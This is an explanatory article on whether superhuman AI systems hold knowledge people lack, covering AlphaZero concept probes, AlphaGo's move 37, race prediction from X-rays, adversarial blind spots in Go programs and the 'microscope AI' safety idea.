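# Learning from superhuman AI: whether machines hold knowledge people cannot yet state, and how interpretability could extract it

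## What it means for a machine to know something people cannot state

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Most researchers want to explain, check or correct a network's behaviour. A smaller group wants to learn from the network. They study systems that do some task better than any person, and ask whether those systems have learned regularities that people have missed.

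McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues gave an early, concise statement of the idea in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). They wrote that systems that exceed human performance "could uncover previously unknown patterns", which might be useful beyond the systems themselves. Most of the authors worked at the AI laboratories DeepMind and Google Brain, and one, Vladimir Kramnik, is a former world chess champion.

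A superhuman system outperforms the best people on a defined task, and the label applies only to that task. AlphaZero, the program that McGrath and colleagues studied, reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but its developers trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy cannot play Go.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) put "know" in quotation marks when they apply it to a machine, and give it a working definition. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means information that helps to solve a task and "unit" means that nothing irrelevant remains in it. For example, a person who has grasped what a beak is can find one on a bird she has never seen. Something counts as a concept if it can be passed to another learner, human or machine,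 and help that learner with a task. This definition does not depend on whether the machine has beliefs or experiences.

### Representations and concept vectors

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. These new numbers are called activations, and together they are the network's representation of the input at that layer.

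In the strict sense of information theory, a layer of a neural network cannot add information to its input. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an encrypted image, which holds exactly as much information as the original although nobody can read it. Unlike encryption, the network's layers make information easier to use, by rearranging the input until a simple calculation can recover something useful, such as how safe a king is in chess.

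The following example of such a calculation uses invented numbers. The layer has only three activations, and there are four chess positions, two with an exposed king and two without.

| Position | Exposed king? | Activations | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (3, 1, 2) | 2 |
| B | yes | (5, 2, 0) | 3 |
| C | no | (3, 4, 2) | −1 |
| D | no | (1, 2, 0) | −1 |

The first activation minus the second separates the exposed kings from the safe ones, but no single activation does. Positions A and C have the same first activation, B and D have the same second, and the third takes the values 2 and 0 in both groups. Subtracting the second activation from the first is the same as multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the vector v = (1, −1, 0) and adding the products. For position A, this gives 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + 2 × 0 = 2.

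The vector v is also a direction in the space of possible representations. Adding v to C's representation, (3, 4, 2), gives (4, 3, 2) and raises the score from −1 to 1. In this sense a concept can be a direction in a layer, and v is its concept vector. The third entry of v is zero, and Schut and colleagues look for vectors in which most entries are zero. This is how they express mathematically their requirement that a concept contain nothing superfluous.

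All this assumes that networks store concepts linearly, so that a weighted sum is enough to read them off. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but defend it on the grounds that linear methods have recovered a wide range of complex concepts from networks in several domains. They concede that it may make them overlook concepts that are not stored linearly. If people already have a name for a concept, researchers can fit the weights to labelled examples (a linear probe). Otherwise they need other tools, such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns its own dictionary of features.

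### How AlphaZero learns and plays

AlphaZero suits this kind of study because it learned without seeing how people play. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave the program no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. It started from random moves and improved by playing against itself. If a human idea turns up inside the network, the network cannot have copied it from human games.

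The program has two parts, a neural network and a look-ahead procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move, p, and a prediction of the game's result, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search follows many possible continuations from the current position. At each step it gives priority to moves that it has seldom tried, that have a high p, and that have led to promising positions so far. The number of visits to each move then determines a second set of move probabilities, π.

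Training ties the two parts together. AlphaZero plays games against itself with the search switched on, and an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters θ so as to reduce

loss = (r − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where r is the actual result of the game. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second pulls the network's own move probabilities towards those that the search produced, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network makes the search better, and a better search produces better games to learn from. What the search first found by calculation gradually becomes something that the network outputs with no look-ahead at all.

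In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the 2021 study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) point out that the network's preferred move is not necessarily the one AlphaZero plays after searching. They examined only the network, which in their view captures the intuitive side of chess. Schut and colleagues used the search as well. This choice affects what a study can claim, because AlphaZero's superhuman play comes from the network and the search together.

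Between input and output lies the network's trunk, a stack of 20 layers. Each layer computes 256 numbers for every square of the board, which makes 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. A layer passes on the list it received and adds a correction to it, so the representation changes step by step. After the trunk the network splits into a "policy head", which outputs the move probabilities, and a "value head", which outputs the expected result. (McGrath and colleagues number the last layer of the trunk 20; Schut and colleagues number it 19.)

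Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero against Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. At one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

The version of Stockfish in that match judged a position by adding up features that people had defined by hand, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Each feature had a weight, set partly by automatic tuning. Chess programs of this type had been beating the best people for years, largely by searching a vast number of positions, so superhuman play alone does not prove that a machine has an idea that people lack. AlphaZero is a better candidate for having such an idea, because it learned its own way of judging positions and searches far fewer of them. It still searches many more than a person could,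 so some of its advantage comes from calculation.

### What machines know and what people know

Schut and colleagues picture knowledge as two overlapping sets, M for what machines know and H for what people know. Each set includes both concepts and the capabilities that go with them. The overlap, M ∩ H, is what both know. H − M is what only people know, which in chess might include a particular opponent's habits, since AlphaZero's input describes the board but not the opponent. M − H is what only machines know.

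Human and machine knowledge overlap even when the program has never seen a human game. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered all twelve of the openings people play most often, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database, and played them frequently during training. Schut and colleagues complain that most interpretability research has stayed within this overlap because researchers look for concepts they already have.

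M − H has a clear meaning only if H is defined. H has to cover more than one player's knowledge, because otherwise any textbook idea new to a beginner would count as a discovery. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because people have built up knowledge of it over a long time, which gives H fairly clear limits, and partly because Elo ratings, which are computed from game results, measure skill. They approximate H with the games of grandmasters, the holders of the highest title in chess. Because games record what strong players do, this version of H can include knowledge the players could not explain. M − H also changes over time, since an idea that people learn from a machine moves into the overlap between M and H.

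Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not possess. They count only the last two as superhuman knowledge. Excluding computing power makes sense under their definition of a concept, because a player who hears only that a long calculation favours a certain move learns something about that position but nothing they can use in the next.

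### Move 37

One proposed example of machine-only knowledge comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Hardly any professional would have played its move 37 in the second game, counting both players' moves. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that commentators first took the move for a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and so is hardly neutral, but later analysis offers some support. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later Go program, would have played the same move after one additional exchange of moves.

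Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaGo learned from human games. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the developers first showed the system thousands of expert games, then had it play against versions of itself. It therefore had a model of how people play, and it departed from that model.

In a post written just after the match, Google put the chance that a person would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same odds for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee Sedol played and which led to his only win. Rarity therefore does not distinguish what machines know from what people know, although people often cite the move 37 figure as a sign of machine originality. A strong move is also not a concept, since anyone can copy move 37 into the same position. If AlphaGo had knowledge in Schut and colleagues' sense, it would be whatever lets a player recognize where else a move of that kind works.

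It is also unclear how new the idea was. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *what was so great about move 37* notes that the move resembles a familiar shape, the shoulder hit, played farther from the edge than usual. On that reading, AlphaGo used a known technique where experience had taught people not to. Google's post fits either account, since it describes solutions that people "either have been trained not to play or would not consider". Hassabis calls the move a glimpse of creativity but says that true invention would take more, such as devising a game as deep as Go.

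### Unspoken skill, new combinations and missing ideas

The uncertainty over move 37 points to a wider ambiguity in saying that people "cannot yet articulate" something. It may mean that they can do it but cannot explain it, that they know all the parts but have never combined them, or that they lack the idea altogether.

People often have skills they cannot explain. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he observed that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face, for instance, without being able to say how. Go is a larger example. Players have long had proverbs and names for good shapes, yet according to *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist managed to turn knowledge of Go into successful rules of thumb for a program. Programs had to learn it from records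 of games or from self-play. When AlphaGo learned from expert games, it acquired a skill that the players had never fully written down.

Such skill belongs in the overlap of M and H, because H includes what people can do as well as what they can say. If a researcher extracted a clear statement of that skill from a network, it would still be worth publishing. But it would describe how Go players already play, and would not obviously make the best of them stronger.

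With new combinations, by contrast, the machine does something that people do not. This category matches what Schut and colleagues describe as new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and move 37 belongs in it if the forum reading is right. People can pass on such knowledge using existing vocabulary. A teacher could say that a shoulder hit so far from the edge is good under certain conditions, and every strong player would understand. The hard part is finding those conditions, and until somebody does, people know the move but not the rule for when to play it.

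Missing ideas are harder to recognise and to teach. A chess player who has never learned about pins, in which a piece cannot safely move because it shields a more valuable one, can still work out in each position that a certain knight should not move. But the player has no concept for what those positions have in common. A network might have concepts of this kind that no person has. Schut and colleagues expect that in some fields people will need new language to understand them. In chess, they avoided the problem by showing champions examples and leaving the concepts largely unnamed.

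A new combination of familiar ideas differs from a missing idea only in degree, which may be why Schut and colleagues treat the two together. A teacher could define a pin in terms of lines, pieces and values, and with enough patience might do the same for almost anything a network computes about a chessboard. In practice, the difference is the length of the explanation. A concept that takes one sentence in familiar terms is a new combination, but if it takes a page of conditions and exceptions, a new word would serve people better, and it makes sense to say that they lacked the idea.

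## The argument that systems better than people hold knowledge useful beyond themselves

McGrath and colleagues put the case for learning from superhuman systems in a single sentence, which leaves several steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. A system that outperforms the best people at a task has information or computation that people lack.
2. Part of this advantage lies in the representations the system has learned, and not only in its search.
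3. Those representations capture something true of the domain, such as chess or the human body, and not only of the data the system learned from.
4. People can compress what the representations capture into something a person can hold in mind and use.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. For instance, a network might have learned something true about the weather that takes a million numbers to write down.

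### What superhuman performance proves by itself

The premise about information and computation is true almost by definition, but it leaves out consistency. A program that had exactly the knowledge of a good radiologist, and applied it as carefully to the last scan of the day as to the first, would have a better record than the radiologist, but she could learn nothing new from it. A machine's advantage over people is therefore better evidence of hidden knowledge when it persists with people who are rested and have plenty of time than when it is measured with people under pressure.

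When a system's advantage over people is more than steadiness, whether people can learn from it depends on the source of that advantage. Schut and colleagues list three sources: computing power, new reasoning and new knowledge. Only the last two can transfer to people, and only if they are small enough to learn.

AlphaZero's networks learned from 44 million games during training, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. Nobody can repeat that experience, but a regularity that emerged from it might still be short enough for people to use, just as a doctor can use the result of a drug trial without rerunning it. The argument depends heavily on what the network stored during training, because a search during play leaves behind only a move.

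### How well chess programs play without search

One way to find out is to switch off the search, as Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues did in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. They also trained a network that never searches. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion estimates. Their network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. It scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

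The programs then played one another, 400 games for each pair, and most of them also tried 10,000 chess puzzles.

| Program | What chooses the move | Elo in the tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | policy network alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | value network alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | network and search (400 simulations) | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
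| Leela Chess Zero | value network alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | network and search (400 simulations) | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | network alone | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | search (50 milliseconds per move) | 2711 | 99.8% |

Even a small search makes a large difference. AlphaZero with 400 simulations is rated 478 points above its value network alone, which under the usual Elo formula means it would score about 94% of the points. The tournament ratings do not convert directly into human ones, but the transformer has both, which allows a rough comparison. It reached 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. AlphaZero's networks rated 300 to 520 points below the transformer in the tournament, so without search they probably play worse than a grandmaster.

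*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a later and stronger Leela network, as playing at grandmaster level from its policy alone, without search. The study's match is a weak test of this, since BT4 won all five games against a player rated just above 2100, and the grandmaster title requires 2500. Grandmaster level is also not superhuman, since people reach it. The top engines still use search, and on the Computer Chess Rating Lists of April 2026, which *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444.

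So the networks hold a great deal of chess skill, but these results do not show that they hold more than the best people do. Overall strength is only a rough measure, because a network could judge some kinds of position better than any grandmaster and still lose games by missing a simple tactic that a short search would catch. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example of judgement that depends little on calculation. In a "fortress", the opponent can never break the weaker side's defence, so looking further ahead brings no new information. The network CF-240M correctly evaluates one such position as drawn and finds the only move that draws. Grandmasters already know about fortresses, but positions like this, where calculation helps little, are the kind of place to look for new ideas.

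Like AlphaZero's network, the transformer learned some of what a search had found. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it had not simply memorised Stockfish's estimates. However, Ruoss and colleagues could not get it to match Stockfish fully.

### Race in X-rays

In radiology, neural networks have used information that experts do not see. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists widely believe is almost impossible. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a random member of a group a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays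 from datasets they had not trained on.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cue the models were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached no more than 0.65. Removing information about bone density barely affected the models' performance, and in most cases they needed only one ninth of the image. The models still performed well when the team filtered out everything except fine texture, leaving a picture that its own radiologists could not recognize as an X-ray. One control suggests that disease played some part, since a model trained on data with equal disease rates across the groups reached only 0.75. The team could not isolate any feature that explained the result.

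Later researchers found simpler cues. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, asked whether the information lies in the brightness of the pixels rather than in anatomy. At least part of it does, because a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey is enough to predict race, according to Sutariya and Petersen (2026) in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. They also cite Lotter (2024), who traced much of the models' ability to technical settings such as the view from which staff take the image. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses software to describe in words how two sets of scans differ, concludes that "non-biological confounders" largely drive the predictions.

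Biology may still play a part, because shades of grey depend on the patient's tissue as well as on the machine's settings, and Gichoya and colleagues' models still worked when all the images came from one hospital and one type of equipment. Its role may be larger in other kinds of image. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) describes the same group's earlier work on skin samples, in which the outer layer of the skin carried part of the signal, and names pigment as a plausible cue.

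If the settings do explain most of the effect in X-rays, the networks have found a real regularity that radiologists had missed, but it is about how hospitals take pictures rather than how bodies differ. The good results on other hospitals' images don't rule this out, because hospitals can share the same habits. Accuracy on new data shows that a pattern is stable without showing what it is about. To learn that, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by comparing X-rays of similar patients taken with different settings.

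A network's task also affects what it stores. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and fitted a race classifier to its representations. The classifier's AUC was only 0.64 on images from the same source and 0.62 on images from another, far below the scores of networks trained to predict race. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis. Showing that a network can learn a pattern when trained on it is therefore poor evidence that a network trained for something else already holds it.

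### Blind spots in Go programs

Board games avoid the problem of hospital habits, because the rules alone determine which moves are good. A program that learns by playing against itself can still pick up rules of thumb that work only in the positions its own games produce.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, and these won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing well. Their most reliable method was a "cyclic" attack, in which KataGo's stones form a ring and the opponent surrounds and captures them. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned to carry it out without computer help and consistently beat superhuman programs with it.

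Go players learn to judge whether surrounded stones can survive among their first skills. A program can lack this skill and still have a high rating, because a rating averages over the games that usually occur. Suppose a certain kind of position arises in one game in 10,000, and a program loses every one of those games. Its win rate drops by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too small to show up in any rating list. But an opponent who can create the position on purpose wins almost every time. In general, a system can perform well on average and still lack basic knowledge, if the situations that require that knowledge are rare in the games or data that produced the average.

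Further training does not easily fix this weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built positions that show the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none held up against newly trained opponents, and most of the attacks that worked reliably were again cyclic.

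Anyone who extracts a rule from a superhuman system should therefore expect it to hold in situations the system has practiced, and should look for counterexamples elsewhere. For Go, this means testing the rule against an opponent who is trying to break it. The attack is also a small success for learning from machines, because a trained program found a strategy and people understood it well enough to win with it. But they learned a fact about Go programs, which would not help them against a strong human player.

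### Whether there is anything short to learn

The remaining objection to the argument is that some domains may have no short explanation. The cyclic attack was simple enough for people to learn, but other knowledge may not be.

A counting argument shows why this is possible. A complete guide to a task can be written as a string of n bits that gives the right answer in every situation. There are 2ⁿ such strings, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ descriptions shorter than n − k bits. Fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can therefore be shortened by more than k bits, which for k = 20 is less than one in a million. So most conceivable tasks have no theory much shorter than the list of answers.

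Real tasks are not random strings. Perfect chess even has a very short description, which is to follow the rules, examine every possible continuation to the end, and choose the best, but nobody can carry it out. So an explanation has to be both short and quick to use, and in some domains there may be no explanation that is both. A network's strength could come from many thousands of small considerations that depend on each other, with no summary that keeps most of the benefit.

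The history of chess adds to this worry. People have studied the game for centuries and kept the useful rules they found. The part that is still unexplained may be unexplained because it has no useful rules small enough for people to manage. If so, people would learn the least from superhuman systems in the areas where those systems are strongest.

The size of the networks gives the objection some support. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters, which would take more than ten months to read aloud at one a second. The smallest transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained has 9 million, a thirtieth as many as their largest. It was rated 274 points lower than the largest but still solved 88.9% of the puzzles, compared with 95.4%. Much of the skill evidently fits into a much smaller network, but 9 million parameters are still far too many for a person to learn.

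Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, offer two replies, although they do not discuss the objection in this form. One is that people can understand a complicated explanation if it consists of simpler parts. Few people could describe every step of assembling an aircraft, but each step makes sense to somebody. This relaxes the premise, since the knowledge can then be spread across a profession and its manuals instead of being held by one person. This reply would not help with a chess idea that a player has to apply alone and under time pressure.

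They also reply that science often gives up some accuracy for a simple mechanism that applies widely. They cite Kepler's orbits as less accurate than Ptolemy's astronomy, but Kepler's tables predicted the planets better than the older tables did. Galileo's account of falling bodies is a better example. It ignores air resistance and so fails for a feather, but later physicists could add air resistance to it. A rule that captures a tenth of a machine's advantage could be worth having for the same reason.

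Nobody can settle the question by proof in any particular case, because there is no general method for showing that a shorter description does not exist. The objection can therefore rest only on repeated failure to find one. It would be stronger if simplified versions of a network lost their advantage long before they were small enough to teach, or if the rules that researchers extracted kept acquiring exceptions. It would be weaker if a short rule recovered a good part of the advantage on new cases, or if people who had studied a few examples improved on others, which Schut and colleagues tested with grandmasters. The X-ray research shows the risk of giving up early. In 2022 the cue seemed to be spread across the whole image, but a year later a simple count of grey levels accounted for at least part of it.

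### Who wants the knowledge

Scientists want this knowledge because a prediction alone does not explain why something happens. Vinuesa and colleagues note that neural networks now match or surpass experts at tasks from protein folding to the control of turbulent flows. They argue that scientists need the mechanisms behind such results to check them and form new hypotheses. In one of their examples, researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a network's prediction among its inputs, to find which structures in a turbulent flow mattered most. They then rewarded a second learning system for acting on those structures, and it controlled the flow very effectively.

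Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, proposes a procedure for extracting knowledge from models. Researchers start with a model that predicts at least as well as the best existing theory. They identify the data on which its predictions depend most, which he calls the machine view, and compare this with what experts consider important. If the two differ, the experts try to explain why. Mengaldo calls the results "interpretability-guided explanations", and they become knowledge only if they survive the usual tests. He illustrates the procedure with a thought experiment about heart recordings and extreme weather.

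The procedure assumes that the model has learned causes rather than coincidences, and Mengaldo warns that a false pattern could lead scientists to look for explanations that don't exist. He also requires the machine view to be accurate, reproducible and understandable, which can be hard to achieve, as the X-ray case shows. Gichoya and colleagues mapped the regions that seemed to matter most for predicting race, but no region stood out consistently, and the models still scored at least 0.67 with those regions covered. Knowing which inputs matter helps little when the information is spread over the whole image. A scientist would also need to know how the network combines them, and Mengaldo considers working that out impractical at present.

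Some safety researchers have another reason to want the knowledge. It might let people benefit from a powerful system without allowing it to act. Evan Hubinger described this idea, "microscope AI", in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post that gives his interpretation of Olah's opinions. Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Under this approach, developers would train a model only to predict data, researchers would study its internals to find out what it had learned, and people would decide what to do with the findings. Olah contrasts Google Translate, which people use for its output, with an imagined tool that would give them access to everything Google Translate has learned about language.

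An obvious objection is that this is slow. A company that lets its system act will usually outpace one whose staff must first understand what the system has learned and then act on it themselves. Olah largely accepts this. He considers microscopes unlikely to be competitive and places them last among four ways interpretability could make AI safer. But he replies that developers do not have to build systems that act. If tools were much better and the leading group were far enough ahead of its rivals, people could rely on microscopes for a while, perhaps long enough to learn how to make such systems safe.

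The strength of this reply depends on the size of the lead, and a group in a close race would have a strong reason to give up the microscope approach. Speed matters less when later steps are slow anyway. If a new drug needs years of trials, a few months spent understanding why a model proposed it add comparatively little delay.

Microscope AI also requires people to extract more knowledge than science does. A biologist can benefit from a single new regularity, even if most of what the model has learned remains unknown. People who want to replace an AI system that acts need enough of its knowledge to do its job nearly as well. Olah believes that researchers could in principle translate a whole network into human-readable code, though the result might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. Code of that size might be enough for an engineer looking for a fault,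 but someone who had to make quick decisions with it would still face the incompressibility problem.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a standard that suits both groups. They judge an interpretability finding by whether it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. By that standard, an unfamiliar pattern in a network is only a starting point. They count Schut and colleagues' chess study among the few cases where researchers have both specified such a use and tested it.

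## Testing first whether the network's representations match human concepts

Studying every activation in AlphaZero's network to find a new idea would be slow and laborious. McGrath and colleagues proposed starting with an easier test, checking whether the network's representations correspond to concepts people already have. If none do, they argued, further study is unlikely to be useful, but if many do, a closer look may well reveal more.

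AlphaZero's representations might not have matched human concepts. Researchers had found human-readable concepts in earlier networks; for example, single units in an image classifier responded to mountain tops or snow. But none of those networks outperformed people, and they may have acquired the concepts from their training data, which people had produced and often sorted into categories they had chosen. AlphaZero learned without human games, so any human concepts in its network would need another explanation, most plausibly that they are useful for playing chess.

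The overlap between human and machine concepts also affects how much people could hope to learn. A partial match would be best for the project, because people need some shared concepts to start making sense of the network but would have nothing to learn from it if all its concepts matched theirs.

### How the probes work

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. This is looser than Schut and colleagues' definition, which requires a concept to be useful and teachable. One of the simplest functions returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others return a count, such as the difference in pawns, or a score on a continuous scale. Once somebody has written the function, a computer can use it to label any number of positions.

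The team took 93 of these functions from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, whose terms also cover threats and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). They used this old version of Stockfish to compare their results with *Game Changer*, a 2019 book by Sadler and Regan about AlphaZero's style. The 93 functions cover only 13 basic ideas, because most ideas have separate values for each side and each phase of the game. The team wrote another 116 functions for narrower facts, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once.

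Chess networks are unusually easy to test for human concepts, because programmers had already turned much of chess theory into code. Many Go terms have no exact definition, although players find them useful. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) therefore probed Go networks using concept labels drawn from the written comments in 10,000 annotated games.

McGrath and colleagues took their chess positions from 100,000 random human games in the ChessBase archive. After removing duplicates, they used 100,000 positions to fit each probe for a continuous concept, 30,000 to tune it and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left about 50,000 training positions for the rarest.

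They then fitted a separate linear probe for each concept, each layer and each of many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. A probe predicts the value of the concept as

g(z) = w · z + b,

where z is the list of activations in the layer, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The fitting procedure looks for the w and b that minimise

loss = (1/N) Σ (w · zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|),

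where cₙ is the true value of the concept in position n, and N is the number of positions. The first term is the average squared error. In the second, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the weights, so every weight that is not zero adds to the loss and most of them end up at zero. The number λ sets how strict this penalty is. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe passes w · z + b through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns it into a number between 0 and 1.

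The team deliberately used simple linear probes, which can only weigh and add up what the layer already provides. A second neural network might learn to work out king safety for itself from the locations of the pieces, so its success would be little evidence about what AlphaZero had learned.

Two controls guard against other ways a probe could succeed without the network having learned the concept. The first fits the same kind of probe to the raw description of the board, before the network processes it. If that probe does just as well, as it does for the number of pieces each side has, the original probe's success is not evidence that the network learned the concept. The second replaces the concept with random numbers, to check that the probes are not simply good at separating arbitrary points.

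### How r² scores a probe

For continuous concepts, McGrath and colleagues measured success with the coefficient of determination, r². It compares the probe's errors with those of somebody who ignores the position and always guesses the average value:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

Suppose a concept has the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four test positions, with an average of 2.5, and a probe predicts 1.2, 1.9, 3.3 and 3.6.

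| True value | Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.16 | 2.25 |
| Sum | | 0.30 | 5.00 |

The result is r² = 1 − 0.30/5.00 = 0.94. Perfect predictions would give 1, and always guessing 2.5 would give 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing again gives 0 and 90% accuracy gives 0.8.

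The team acknowledges that no value of r² marks the point at which a concept is present, and they put more weight on comparisons. Since they fitted every probe the same way on the same positions, a difference in score between two layers or two checkpoints must come from the network. For each concept, they plotted the scores on a grid of layers against training steps, which they called a what-when-where plot.

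### What the probes found in AlphaZero

The most complex concept, Stockfish's total score for a position, was surprisingly easy to predict from the network's activations. The r² of this prediction was very low early in training and began to rise substantially only after about 16,000 of the million training steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, it exceeded 0.75 after 10 layers in every checkpoint. Predictions of many other concepts started to improve at around 32,000 steps, in the same period that the network settled on standard openings. McGrath and colleagues found much the same pattern in a second training run.

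Concepts that involve attacks, such as whether the player can capture the enemy queen, became easier to read over the first several layers. This is partly because each step of the network's calculation combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to connect a bishop with a queen at the far end of a diagonal. One concept, whether the opponent could give checkmate at once if it were the opponent's turn, kept getting easier to read through the whole network. The team concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead without help from the search.

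By contrast, the scores for threats and for imbalance (Stockfish's adjustment for combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops) peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. Either later layers use this information and then discard it, or they store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. In both cases, examining only the last layer would have missed it.

A few concepts never appeared, and most of the weak results involved pawns. One example is the number of a player's pawns on the same colour squares as the player's only bishop. The penalty on weights may partly explain this, since there are more pawns than any other kind of piece, and a probe would need many weights to cover them.

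McGrath and colleagues also asked which concepts matter to the network's estimate of who is winning. They predicted the value head's output from six of Stockfish's terms, without using the network's activations. Material became important first, from about 16,000 training steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Space mattered little and imbalance hardly at all. When the team predicted the output from piece counts alone, the weights approached the values that chess books give for each piece.

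Kramnik, the former world champion, reached a similar view after looking at 100 random games between each pair of successive versions, before he saw the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps evaluated pieces only crudely, while the version at 32,000 evaluated them soundly. He saw the main improvement from 32,000 to 64,000 steps in king safety. This agreement makes it less likely that the order of learning is an artefact of Stockfish's terms.

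### The positions where the probe was most wrong

Prediction errors may be noise, but they should have something in common if the network judges some kind of position differently from the people who wrote the concept. McGrath and colleagues looked for such a pattern in the errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score in layer 10 of the fully trained network. They examined the worst 0.05% of predictions, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

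The pattern arises because the two programs search differently. Stockfish keeps searching while pieces are being exchanged and evaluates the position only after the exchanges end, so its evaluation function does not need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network does need to account for the capture. The probe was fitted to reproduce Stockfish's evaluation, but from activations that already reflected the capture.

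This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint that the team tried, so they did not pick it for being striking. It shows that people can work out what a network's departures from a human concept mean, though in this case the meaning was something every beginner knows. A gap between a network and a hand-written formula can come from a shortcoming in the formula, and the 209 formulas in this study cover only a small part of human chess knowledge.

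### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

A high probe score shows that a concept is easy to recover from the activations, but not that the network relies on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. The probe may also have picked up something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues accept both points. They say that testing on new positions shows that anything the probe picked up instead reliably accompanies the concept, but not whether the network computes the concept itself.

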